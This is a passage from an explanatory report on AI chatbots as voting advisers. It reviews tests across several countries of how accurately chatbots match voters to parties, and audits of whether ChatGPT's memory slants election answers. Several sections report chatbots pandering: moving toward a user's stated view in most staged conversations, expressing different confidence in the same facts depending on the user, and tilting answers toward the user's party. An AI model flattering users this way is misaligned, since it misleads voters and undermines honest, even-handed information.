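Somebody has to write the perspectives, and a carelessly written one could be a caricature. Hall suggests that companies ask political groups to write their own, let anyone publish one in a marketplace, or base them on the speeches and writings of well-known politicians. A perspective written by a party would be authentic but close to campaign material. A marketplace needs a ranking, which again raises the question of whom the company favours, and an assistant that shows two perspectives side by side has to choose which two.

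The length of the menu is another problem. One reader of Hall's article wanted to add old-school Republicans, social democrats and Greens, and a box where people could describe themselves in their own words. Hall also worries that people who choose a perspective in advance could end up in an echo chamber, and leaves open how much less people would use an assistant that made them choose.

For Carol, the larger difficulty is that each perspective combines views on many issues. "Progressive" covers immigration and policing as well as rent, and she has told ChatGPT only that prices worry her. Adam Johnson in West Virginia, whose views cross party lines, wouldn't fit any of the obvious labels. Choosing from the menu encourages voters to stereotype themselves, although it does prevent the assistant from doing so in secret. The menu is more useful for learning how libertarians see a race than for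 deciding how to vote in it.

### Telling Carol, and asking her first

A simpler remedy is for the assistant to say what it is using. ChatGPT could begin, "I'm using what you told me in March about your overtime." Carol would know that the answer was personalized, and she would see from the date that the information might be old. She could also correct mistakes, such as the assumption that the church reading was for her.

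Disclosure works well for the facts an assistant uses about someone, but less well for the influence those facts have on its reply. ChatGPT's list of sources can leave out part of what shaped a reply, and so can its explanation of that reply. Telling the user about a slant also doesn't remove it. Carol might read "As a union member, you'll want to know about the Democrat's labour record" and feel understood, when the assistant has assumed what she wants.

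After getting Claude's recommendations, the Astral Codex Ten blogger asked what it would recommend if it knew nothing about the person asking. Claude changed four of its picks, and the blogger liked three of the new ones better. This was one person's informal experiment, but an assistant could easily do something similar for Carol by comparing the answer based on her message alone with the answer that also uses her history. Any difference would show her what her history had changed, which a list of sources can't do.

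ChatGPT could ask permission first: "Shall I use your rent and income to estimate what each plan would mean for you?" Someone who left memory on to get better recipes has hardly agreed to political profiling. Saying yes to that question would come much closer to the consent that European law requires, because the question specifies the data and the purpose.

Permission doesn't make an assistant's inferences more reliable, though. If Carol lets ChatGPT consider her church, it still doesn't know what she thinks about abortion, and it should ask for her view if the subject matters to her vote. Some people would also happily agree to hear only their own side. An assistant can do this if they ask, as long as it doesn't leave out important facts.

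Consent also goes out of date. A voter who agreed in January to let the assistant use everything may have forgotten by November, and may have changed their mind about taxes. If the assistant asked again at each election, Carol could answer with one tap, and could also mention that she stopped working overtime in June.

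## How accurately assistants match voters to parties and candidates

An assistant that asks Carol good questions can still name the wrong candidate. Since 2025, regulators, researchers and reporters have tested how often chatbots get this wrong, mostly in countries with many parties. In most tests, they gave chatbots the views of invented or surveyed voters and compared the recommendations with some other standard. The chatbots tended to find the correct side of politics but often picked the wrong party on that side. In the United States, they also made mistakes about who was on the ballot.

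### A favourite party on each side

The Dutch data protection authority based its October 2025 warning on a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. The authority invented voters with views typical of each party in parliament. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 voters per party, which would make 3,000 across the fifteen parties, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports a total of 1,500. The 1,500 figure may be the number for each of the two voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, that the authority used for comparison.

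Each chatbot had to name the three parties that best matched each voter. In over 56% of cases, the first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Each of the fifteen parties had the same number of voters in the test, so an accurate chatbot would have put those two first in about 13% of cases.

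Several parties, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly. This error is worse than a poor guess about a voter with an unusual mix of opinions, because anyone with a table of the parties' positions could have found the right answer.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left and one on the right had "sucked up all the votes" in their corners. He suggested that a language model picks whichever party seems a safe choice for the voter's side, and that it can fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues. The chatbots may have favoured these two parties partly because they were well known, since both were leading in the forecasts. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage,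 surprisingly often.

Stephanie Brandl and colleagues found a similar pattern in Denmark when they tested several leading models in February and March 2026, including some from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. They built fictitious voters from the answers real candidates had given to a news outlet's election quiz. According to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release about the work, the models recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest and largest parties, so how well known a party is can't fully explain the pattern.

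Brandl and colleagues also had the models take the quiz themselves, and all of them scored in the centre or left of it. Those results would not predict so many recommendations for Liberal Alliance. A model's own answers to political questions are therefore a poor guide to which parties it will recommend to other people.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, ran a smaller test before Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election. Its researchers used Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, to write five sets of beliefs, each identical to one party's positions. They gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini ten times and asked directly whom to vote for, and another ten times and asked for percentage matches. Liberties points out that a perfect system would name the matching party every time.

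Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that both chatbots often failed to match voters to the right party. They usually recognised the views of Fidesz, the governing party, but often directed voters who shared the views of its main rival, Tisza, to other parties. Tisza, which went on to win two-thirds of the seats, had become prominent only about two years earlier, so the models had probably learned much less about it than about Fidesz. GMX reports that some answers suggested parties that weren't running.

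The chatbots also gave different answers when the researchers repeated a question word for word. Both the percentage for a given party and the list of parties changed. StemWijzer, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same answers. A Hungarian who asked ChatGPT only once would not have known that asking again might have produced another party.

### Gemini's advice to German voters

Even inaccurate advice could improve on how people vote without it. Atkinson and Saproza studied this using the answers of 6,022 voters surveyed after Germany's 2025 election. Each voter had given a position on tax, immigration and climate and rated how much each issue mattered, from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received only those answers and named one party for each person. Atkinson and Saproza then measured how well that party fitted the voter, using the weighted distance formula from Lena's example and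 the positions that political scientists had assigned to seven parties in an expert survey.

For just over half of the respondents, Gemini picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It picked the same party for just over a third and a worse fit for about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to bringing the voter and the party about 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance, measured on a scale from 1 to 11.

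An assistant can easily do well in that comparison, because people who chose a party for its leader, or to keep another party out, may count as having voted badly. A harder test is whether it names the party that the formula would have picked from the experts' positions. Gemini's choice differed from this expert model's for 32% of respondents.

Many of those differences favoured the far-right AfD, which Gemini recommended to 29% of respondents. The expert model recommended it to 19–20%, and about 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% in the expert model. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended the Social Democrats to most of the people the expert model matched with Die Linke. As in the Netherlands, Gemini's mismatches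 were mostly between parties on the same side of the political spectrum.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible reasons for the extra recommendations. Gemini's training data may have contained more about the AfD than about smaller parties, or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. It may also recommend a party that would move policy in the voter's direction over the party closest to the voter's views, and by that standard some of the extra recommendations would not be mistakes. Gemini gave only a party's name, so nobody can tell which of these happened.

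When the researchers ran the whole test again, Gemini matched 85% of respondents to the same party as before. The other 15% would have received different advice just by asking twice. But the totals for each party hardly changed, so the tilt towards the AfD was not due to chance.

The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for people with the least education than for those with the most. The least interested and least educated voters gained more because the parties they had voted for were further from their views, not because Gemini matched them more accurately. They are also the people least likely to visit a site like Wahl-O-Mat.

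It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real conversations. Three issues are very few for choosing a party, and Gemini processed the voters in tables of twenty, so it may have treated them differently from one person asking for help. People also don't usually give their opinions as numbers. If someone types "I'm worried about immigration", the assistant has to decide whether that means 7 or 11, which could determine whether it matches them with the CDU/CSU or the AfD.

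### One opinion and the Japanese Communist Party

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested how chatbots respond to voters who say very little about themselves. In the last week before Japan's election of 8 February 2026, they asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of eleven parties an invented voter should support. Each voter had a gender, a region, an urban or rural home, and either one policy stance or none. They sent all 1,100 possible combinations to each model daily for five to seven days, for a total of 36,300 profiles.

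The voter's policy stance affected recommendations far more than anything else. Miyazaki and Hall estimated its effect at 50 to 98 percentage points, although it was smaller for some issues and models. When voters supported amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the share of answers recommending the governing Liberal Democratic Party rose by 50 to 68 points, and when they opposed the amendment, the Communist Party's share rose by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. Changing the voter's gender or region changed recommendations by only 0.5 to 7 points.

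According to Free Systems, all five models favoured the Communists when a voter gave a left-leaning stance, although the party held only about 0.9% of seats in the lower house. In March, the researchers repeated the test on four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and saw the same pattern, so the problem was not limited to the cheaper models in the main test.

The recommendation is partly right, because the Communist Party does oppose amending the constitution. But two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, oppose it too, so a voter who has given only that opinion fits all three equally well. The assistant could name all three or ask another question. Instead, the models kept choosing the same party, which is the kind of shared error that supporters of refusal fear.

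### What the models could read

Miyazaki and Hall trace the preference for the Communists to the sources the models could reach. The party publishes a daily newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (Red Flag), on a website open to everyone, including AI companies' software. Japan's big news organisations try to block that software using robots.txt, a file that states which pages of a website automated programs may fetch. They do this mainly because of copyright concerns, according to APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*. A model that searches the web for help with a voting question may therefore find the party's version of events more easily than an independent one.

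The links in the answers give this explanation some support. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers in 13%. The researchers also asked four models to sort thirty web addresses into news media and public relations. The models reliably recognised newspapers and television networks, but they often classified Akahata as news too. Miyazaki and Hall don't consider this a clear mistake, because Akahata has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary-looking news stories.

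Other results fit the explanation less well. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, in 48% and 41% of answers, yet they showed the largest shifts towards the Communists. If reading the party's website were the main cause, GPT-5 Mini should have shown the largest shift. Letting Grok search posts on X as well as the web changed each party's share by less than two points. Links are also an imperfect record of what a model has read, since Gemini included them in only 0.1% of its answers. Miyazaki and Hall caution that the citations don't explain the differences between models.

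Access to sources probably contributes to the Japanese pattern, but van der Burgt's account of the Dutch results could also explain much of it. The Communists may be the party that Japanese writing most often connects with defending the constitution, which would lead a model given only that issue to name them first. Running the same model with and without access to the blocked newspapers would help separate the two explanations.

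If sources matter, publishers that block AI companies to protect their work may be giving parties more influence over voters. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) reuses the Japanese questions to measure how much web pages written for chatbots change which parties an assistant mentions.

### Candidates who are not on the ballot

The European and Japanese tests gave chatbots a short list of national parties. An American ballot is harder because it depends on the voter's address and may include a dozen races. In October 2026, the Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every county in the United States. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report on more than 3,000 of them in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*.

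Every American voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides didn't say which congressional district the voter's address was in. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one. So only about two in five guides gave the right district, and about one in nine directed the voter to candidates they couldn't vote for.

Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest mistakes, mainly because they usually left the district out. Ranking assistants by errors alone would favor those that don't answer, even though a voter would still have to look up the race elsewhere.

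Carol is asking about a Senate race, which is the same across Ohio, so her district doesn't matter. But the chatbots got Senate races wrong too. ChatGPT invented one in Missouri. In Wyoming, Claude presented Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the Senate candidates, when Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of schools. Even a careful comparison of those two on the cost of living wouldn't help someone choose a senator.

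The reporters traced some errors to websites that seemed to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". This is better evidence about sources than the Japanese study has, because the reporters found the same mistake on the site and in the answer. It also suggests that using official sources could reduce errors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both arranged to get official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, but the Post still found significant errors. Amazon stopped Alexa from writing voter guides.

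Chatbots also get simpler questions wrong. A separate study of seven chatbots in October, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, adds that Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

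### Which answer counts as right

The researchers used different standards for a good recommendation, so their error rates can't go into a single ranking.

| Standard | Where researchers used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The party the person voted for | Germany | People vote for reasons other than policy |
| The closest party according to experts | Germany | The result depends on the issues, the experts and the formula |
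| The party or candidate whose views the profile copies | Netherlands, Denmark, Hungary | Few real voters agree with one party on everything |
| The official list of races and candidates | United States | It can't show which candidate suits the voter |

Whether the same advice counts as a success or a failure can depend on the standard used to judge it. Gemini helped four times as many Germans as it harmed when judged against people's actual votes, but it got almost a third of them wrong when judged against the expert model.

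The mix of voters matters as much. The 56% in the Dutch test is damning only because each party had an equal number of voters. A sample of real Dutch voters would have included many more with views close to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, so a high figure for the two leading parties would have been less surprising. The German study used real voters, so the AfD's 29% can be judged only against the 19–20% from the expert model.

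A copied profile is the simplest test to score, but it is too easy in one way, because someone who agrees with the Christian Democrats on every question should be the easiest voter to match. Adam Johnson, the West Virginian whose views cross party lines, is much more typical of the people who need help. The chatbots' failures on the easy cases are therefore a bad sign. On harder cases, they could fail even more often, or the best options could be so nearly tied that a mistake hardly matters.

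Good voting aids also disagree with each other, since they choose different issues and place the parties differently. Atkinson and Saproza mention earlier research in which chatbots struggled to place German parties, judged against the parties' own replies to Wahl-O-Mat, but a party may describe itself more favorably than an expert would. A useful test would give the same voters to two respected voting aids and report how often the aids agree. Gemini's 68% agreement with the expert model would look respectable if the aids agreed on 75% of voters, and poor if they agreed on 95%.

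### What the errors mean for the four views

Supporters of refusal can point to the tilt towards a few parties. Van der Burgt wants chatbots to decline voting advice as they decline to help someone build a weapon. In the German test, following Gemini's advice would have moved most of the votes it changed closer to the voters' own views, but it would also have given the AfD nine or ten points more than the expert model did. Someone who cares mainly about individual voters could welcome advice that someone concerned with the fairness of the whole election could want to forbid. Better average accuracy won't settle this disagreement if the remaining errors still favour one party.

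A balanced answer avoids some of these mistakes, because the assistant can describe both Reiwa and the Communists instead of breaking a tie between them. But it needs the right candidates and decent sources as much as a recommendation does. A comparison that took its facts from Akahata would favour the Communists for every reader. The Post's voter guides were wrong even though the reporters had asked only for the races and candidates.

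The Japanese models responded strongly to the voter's one statement about policy and hardly at all to gender or region, which is what supporters of matching want. But they had trouble with the last step, choosing among parties with similar positions. Adding a question on which those parties differ, like the ones in Belgium's Stemtest, could fix much of this.

Better sources would help too. Michel Schimpf and colleagues built Wahl.Chat for the 2025 German election to answer from party manifestos. If a manifesto doesn't cover a question, the chatbot tells the user so. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that Wahl.Chat was less biased than ChatGPT, but admitted that a determined user could still push it towards a biased answer.

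Carol may be easier to match than a Dutch or German voter because her race has two main candidates from opposing parties. In such a race, a chatbot that reliably finds the right side will usually find the right candidate. This is an inference, since none of the matching tests used an American Senate race. Chris Johnson, who was choosing between Republicans in a primary, and Robert Siebelink, who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from, wouldn't have this advantage. Both need an assistant to tell similar candidates apart, which the chatbots did worst at.

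The fourth view gets the least support. Most of the errors came from wrong information about parties, candidates and ballots, which more information about the voter would not correct. The Dutch chatbots overlooked the Christian Democrats even when given a complete description of a Christian Democratic voter. Claude could not have worked out from Carol's union job or her church that Curt Meier was running for treasurer.

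## Whether memory and past conversations slant the answers

Even an assistant that names the right candidates could describe them differently depending on what it remembers about the user. Testing this requires asking the same question with and without memory, in accounts that real people have used for months.

The Algorithms+Elections Project did this just before the 2026 midterms. Between 31 October and 3 November, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers their party, their ideology, how they felt about each party and how they planned to vote for the Senate. The researchers didn't share these answers with ChatGPT, so it could infer a participant's politics only from what was already in the account.

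Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of questions through their own account, asking each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, and one was almost the same as Carol's.

Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer's slant from −3 (strongly towards the Democrats) to +3 (strongly towards the Republicans). The researchers showed the judges all four answers to a question side by side, in shuffled order, and didn't reveal which ones had drawn on memory. A judge's own political lean matters less in this kind of comparison, because if it rates every answer half a point too far to the left, the differences between the answers stay the same.

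### Separating memory from chance

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that chatbots' answers vary between attempts as well as between people. If Carol asked her question once with memory on and once with it off, she couldn't tell whether a difference came from memory or from asking twice. The Astral Codex Ten blogger got different advice on four races after telling Claude to ignore who was asking, but some of those picks might have changed if the blogger had just asked again.

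The Princeton researchers asked twice in each setting to measure chance variation and subtract it. P₁ and P₂ are the ratings of the two answers with memory, and T₁ and T₂ are the ratings of the two without it. The vertical bars below mean the size of a gap, regardless of direction.

memory effect = average of |P₁ − T₁|, |P₁ − T₂|, |P₂ − T₁| and |P₂ − T₂|, minus the average of |P₁ − P₂| and |T₁ − T₂|

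Answers vary by chance even when the memory setting stays the same, so the memory effect is the average gap between answers from different settings minus the average gap between answers from the same setting. Suppose one voter's answers score −2 and −1 with memory on, and 0 and 0 with it off. The four gaps between settings are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The gaps within settings are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The memory effect is therefore 1 point.

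For a single voter, this figure is unreliable and can be negative, because two answers are too few to show how much the answers vary. Over many voters and questions, the errors tend to cancel, so the average would be close to zero if memory had no effect.

The result can understate how far memory moves an answer. Suppose answers without memory are equally likely to score 0 or 1, and memory lowers every score by one point, to −1 or 0. The average gap is then 1 between answers from different settings and 0.5 between answers from the same setting, so the formula gives half a point instead of one.

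The formula follows the project's diagram of its method. The project's written summary instead compares the gap between settings with the gap between two answers given without memory. In that version, memory could also produce an effect by making answers vary more, without pushing them towards either party.

### What changed when memory was on

The memory effect was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If memory made no difference, chance would produce an effect this large less than one time in a thousand.

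Memory changed the slant most for questions about news. In April, CJR had noted that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the way chatbots present news. Carol probably wouldn't watch for slant when she asks what happened at a rally, as she might when she asks whom to vote for.

The formula ignores direction, so the researchers also checked whether memory moved answers towards the participant's own party. On average it did, by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. The statistical evidence for this is weaker, since the project reports only that chance would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. Comparing this 0.10 with the memory effect of 0.12 does not show how much of that effect comes from telling people what they want to hear, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the first figure but both count in the second.

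The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to the voting-advice questions. ChatGPT gave both with memory on, but there would be about a one in four chance of that even if memory had no influence. The difference in slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

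The project published two real examples. A Republican asked whom to vote for in Ohio's Senate race and gave prescription drug costs as the main concern. The judges rated the answer −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. A Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3.

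Both answers moved towards the voter's party, which made the Republican's answer more balanced and the Democrat's much less balanced. If ChatGPT's ordinary answers lean left, as readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study thought, memory may correct the lean for Republicans and add to it for Democrats. The project's summary describes personalised answers as containing more partisan slant, but its formula only shows that memory changes the slant. To show that memory increases it, the researchers would have to compare how far the answers are from zero with memory on and off.

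An average shift of 0.1 points is too small for a reader to notice. But it could come from a tiny change in everyone's answers or a large change in a few, like the one in Michigan. Whether it affects any votes depends on how persuasive a slanted answer is, which other experiments have measured.

Shifts towards each user's own party also don't all help the same side. If Democrats and Republicans use ChatGPT about equally, the shifts will mostly cancel out in the vote count. In Japan, by contrast, chatbots repeatedly recommended the Communists to left-leaning voters, so their errors added up. Even if the shifts cancel out, they would still give Democrats and Republicans different impressions of the same candidates.

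These results are preliminary. The project published them on 9 November, six days after collecting the last answers, and warned that the numbers could change. The figures were the same when the Algorithms+Elections Project published the post again on 18 November, but the fuller report, with more experiments and audits, was still to come. Participants had to let researchers send questions through their accounts, which many people would refuse to do. The audit also couldn't detect tailoring based on a user's name or approximate location, because ChatGPT often has access to both even with memory off.

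The audit also covered only four days, and answers about candidates can change during a campaign. Kulp reports that in MIT's study of the 2024 campaign, the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over time. Another MIT team, led by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, is studying how answers vary between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

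### Chatbots that come round to the user's view

Tests with invented users have found much larger effects. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 play five political characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, who talked to ChatGPT about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. It played each character in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone, and the researchers ran the conversations 100 times for each of the fifteen combinations. They repeated the experiment with Grok.

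The characters never stated an ideology, but their views made it fairly easy to guess. The populist, for example, argued that mass immigration mainly benefits corporations and political elites. When the researchers showed GPT-4o only the opening messages, it had moderate success at identifying which of the five characters was speaking and did much better at telling liberals, centrists and conservatives apart.

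*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the view the character had started with in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative characters, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The effect appeared quickly, and some replies encouraged users to act on their views in the real world. The abstract of another version of the paper adds that the effect was strongest for extreme or confrontational characters.

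Some of that agreement may have been justified. The centrist character argued that vaccines are broadly safe and effective, which a chatbot should say to anyone. The researchers had also told the characters to keep trying to persuade the chatbot until they succeeded or gave up, which gave a polite chatbot many chances to concede a point. The differences in confidence are harder to justify, since the evidence for a factual claim is the same whoever is asking.

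These conversations mainly show how a chatbot responds to an argument in progress. With memory off, Carol could still get this kind of treatment if she started defending rent control.

### Opinions planted in memory

In 2025, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu directly tested the effect of stored opinions, using new ChatGPT accounts and the GPT-4o model. They invented a Republican and a Democrat, each with four opinions, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They gave ChatGPT these opinions through either custom instructions or memory, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. A third account had no stored opinions.

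Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had difficulty getting ChatGPT to save the opinions to memory. They repeated the opinions up to ten times without giving reasons, and it saved none of them. It began to save opinions only when they discussed the reasons with it. They sent about thirty messages expressing the Republican's doubts about diversity programmes and vaccination, but ChatGPT disputed them, so they eventually ordered it to remember them. The present memory system, which goes through past chats automatically, probably needs less prompting.

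The clearest differences came from custom instructions. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders to the Republican, and renewable energy and girls' education to the Democrat. Memory produced subtler differences. When asked whether voter registration should be necessary, ChatGPT briefly mentioned problems with the current system to the Democrat and the account without opinions, but not to the Republican.

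For most questions, though, the researchers collected only one answer in each condition, so they could not measure and subtract the variation due to chance. They scored how similar two answers' wording was by dividing the number of distinct words the answers shared by the number of distinct words that appeared in either. With memory, the Republican's and the Democrat's answers scored 0.24 on average. The Republican's answers from memory scored 0.23 against the same Republican's answers from custom instructions. By this measure, two answers for the same Republican differed about as much as answers for a Republican and a Democrat.

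Word overlap is a crude measure because it counts synonyms as differences and ignores which position an answer supports. ChatGPT's answer to the Republican with custom instructions included a call to finish barriers on the border, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the study is weaker evidence that memory affects the answers, and it found no link between a character's politics and the news stories ChatGPT selected. Those stories changed a lot when the researchers asked the same question on another day.

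### Histories from real people

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations instead of invented characters. They asked 38 American students to spend two weeks using a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask an assistant. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, mostly about coursework, writing and everyday life.

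The researchers then had two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, explain a policy the government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, taxes and immigration. For each subject, the same model wrote one explanation with the student's whole history and one without it. The students saw both in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their political views. The researchers were testing for perspective sycophancy, their term for mirroring a user's point of view too closely.

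Having a history made no statistically significant difference on its own. Its effect depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. The researchers asked each model to guess, and 71% of students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude's. Explanations written with the history matched a student's views more closely when the student called the guess very accurate than when the model didn't try to guess. The difference was about a quarter of a point for GPT-4.1 Mini and nearly half a point for Claude.

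A model can therefore have a long history of someone's coursework and recipes without slanting its answers towards their politics. But the students rated both the guesses and the explanations, and someone who felt that the model understood them may have rated both more generously. The students also rated the two explanations differently 48% of the time, but without a second explanation from the same setting, nobody can tell how much of that was chance.

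Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, so they had a model write a memory profile of each student and used it in a separate test on personal advice. With the profiles, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with users who had behaved badly rose by 45 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 33 points. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, showed no significant change. The questions weren't political, but GPT-5.1's result suggests that a memory profile doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

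States United tried to find out whether browsing history affects election answers. In early 2026, its researchers asked Google's AI search summaries questions about voting, once in a private browser window and once in a Google account that had often visited sites casting doubt on American elections. But Google had begun to replace its written summaries with lists of links, and all 79 answers in the Google account were links only. The researchers therefore couldn't isolate the effect of the account's history.

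They could still compare the links. The sceptical account got an average of 1.9 links to state government sites per answer, compared with 1.6 for link-only answers in the private window. It got 0.8 links to unreliable or mixed sources, such as YouTube and Reddit, compared with 0.7. Google does not seem to have steered the account towards election denial. However, slant is most likely to show in written explanations, and there were none to compare.

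### Why staged tests find more

The tests differed in how much they told the assistant about someone's politics.

| Test | How the assistant could learn the user's politics | How the test dealt with chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Real users' ChatGPT accounts | Two answers in each setting | Shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Political arguments in the same conversation | 100 runs of each character and tone | Movement towards the user's view in 60–90% of conversations |
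| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | Four planted opinions | Mostly one answer per condition | Different reasoning and vocabulary |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of real messages | One answer with the history and one without | Closer match only when the model could infer the user's views |
| States United | Sceptical browsing history | Average over 79 answers | Similar sources, but no written answers to compare |

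Most people don't argue about politics with ChatGPT, so the Princeton average probably combines many users whose politics ChatGPT could hardly guess with a few who had made theirs obvious. If memory shifted answers by half a standard deviation for one user in five and did nothing for the rest, the average shift would be 0.10 standard deviations, which is what the researchers found. This is only one possible explanation, but the researchers could test it by asking ChatGPT to guess each participant's party, as Jain and colleagues did, and checking whether the shift was larger where it guessed correctly.

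The questions differed too. OpenAI has worked specifically to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, so one would expect it to be most careful about a Senate race. A long argument about vaccines leaves more opportunity for its answers to shift. Each Princeton answer was also a single reply, whereas the characters in *AI Pandering* kept pushing for several turns.

The models' age may also explain some of the gap. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested GPT-4o, and the political explanations in Jain and colleagues' study came from models released in the first half of 2025. The Princeton audit is the best guide to what American voters saw in November 2026, because it used the real product and subtracted chance variation. The staged tests are better evidence of what can happen to someone who makes their politics clear.

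Carol has never discussed politics with ChatGPT, so its memory would probably change her answer very little. Someone who has argued with it about immigration all year should expect a larger shift. Deleting a few memories might not prevent the shift. According to CJR, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back memories users had deleted.

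### Useful relevance or slant

Some of the differences that the judges rated as slant may have been useful. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a voter takes insulin, and one Senate candidate voted to cap its price. Mentioning that vote makes the answer more relevant, but it also moves the judges' rating towards that candidate. ChatGPT should mention it to both a Democrat and a Republican who take insulin, which would move both ratings in the same direction. If ChatGPT mentions it only to voters from the candidate's own party, it is slanting the answer.

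The shift towards participants' own parties is therefore better evidence of slant than the overall memory effect. But it isn't conclusive, because people's circumstances and politics are correlated. Gun owners, for example, are more likely to be Republicans. If ChatGPT remembers a question about cleaning a rifle and puts gun policy first, the judges may record a shift to the right even though ChatGPT didn't infer the voter's party. To separate the effect of circumstances from that of politics, researchers need invented users with the same circumstances and different politics, but these are less realistic than actual accounts.

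Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgement. They think some mirroring may help in personal advice but be unsuitable in political discussions, where an assistant should recognise the user's views and introduce others when appropriate. They also argue that answers to a clear factual question shouldn't vary noticeably with the user's history.

By that standard, the different levels of confidence described in *AI Pandering* are slant. Differences in news sources are harder to judge. A conservative may believe an accurate report more readily from an outlet they already trust, so it can help to choose a link to suit the reader, as long as both outlets report the same facts. But if one reader gets a link to a correction and another gets a link to the original false claim, the assistant has given them different facts.

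Emphasis is harder to judge, and the Princeton researchers think most of the slant came from it. It helps to know whether memory adds material or replaces it. If Carol's answer contains everything it would have contained without memory, plus a paragraph on overtime, the only drawback is that it takes longer to read. But the answers with memory were slightly shorter on average, so personal material may often have replaced something else. The researchers could check by listing the facts about each candidate in all four answers and counting those that appeared only when memory was off.

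The Michigan recommendation could be relevant or slanted, depending on what the voter had told ChatGPT before. If the voter had explained in earlier chats which policies they thought would protect democracy, a supporter of matching might accept the recommendation, as long as ChatGPT said it was using those chats and the voter could correct it. If ChatGPT had only guessed that the voter was a Democrat, it was just recommending the voter's own party.

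## When assistants refuse, hedge or name a candidate, and for whom

In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. Other testers that autumn had little trouble getting chatbots to name one. Part of the gap comes from how the testers worded their questions. But assistants also differ, and some answer certain kinds of voters more readily than others.

### Five possible replies to Carol

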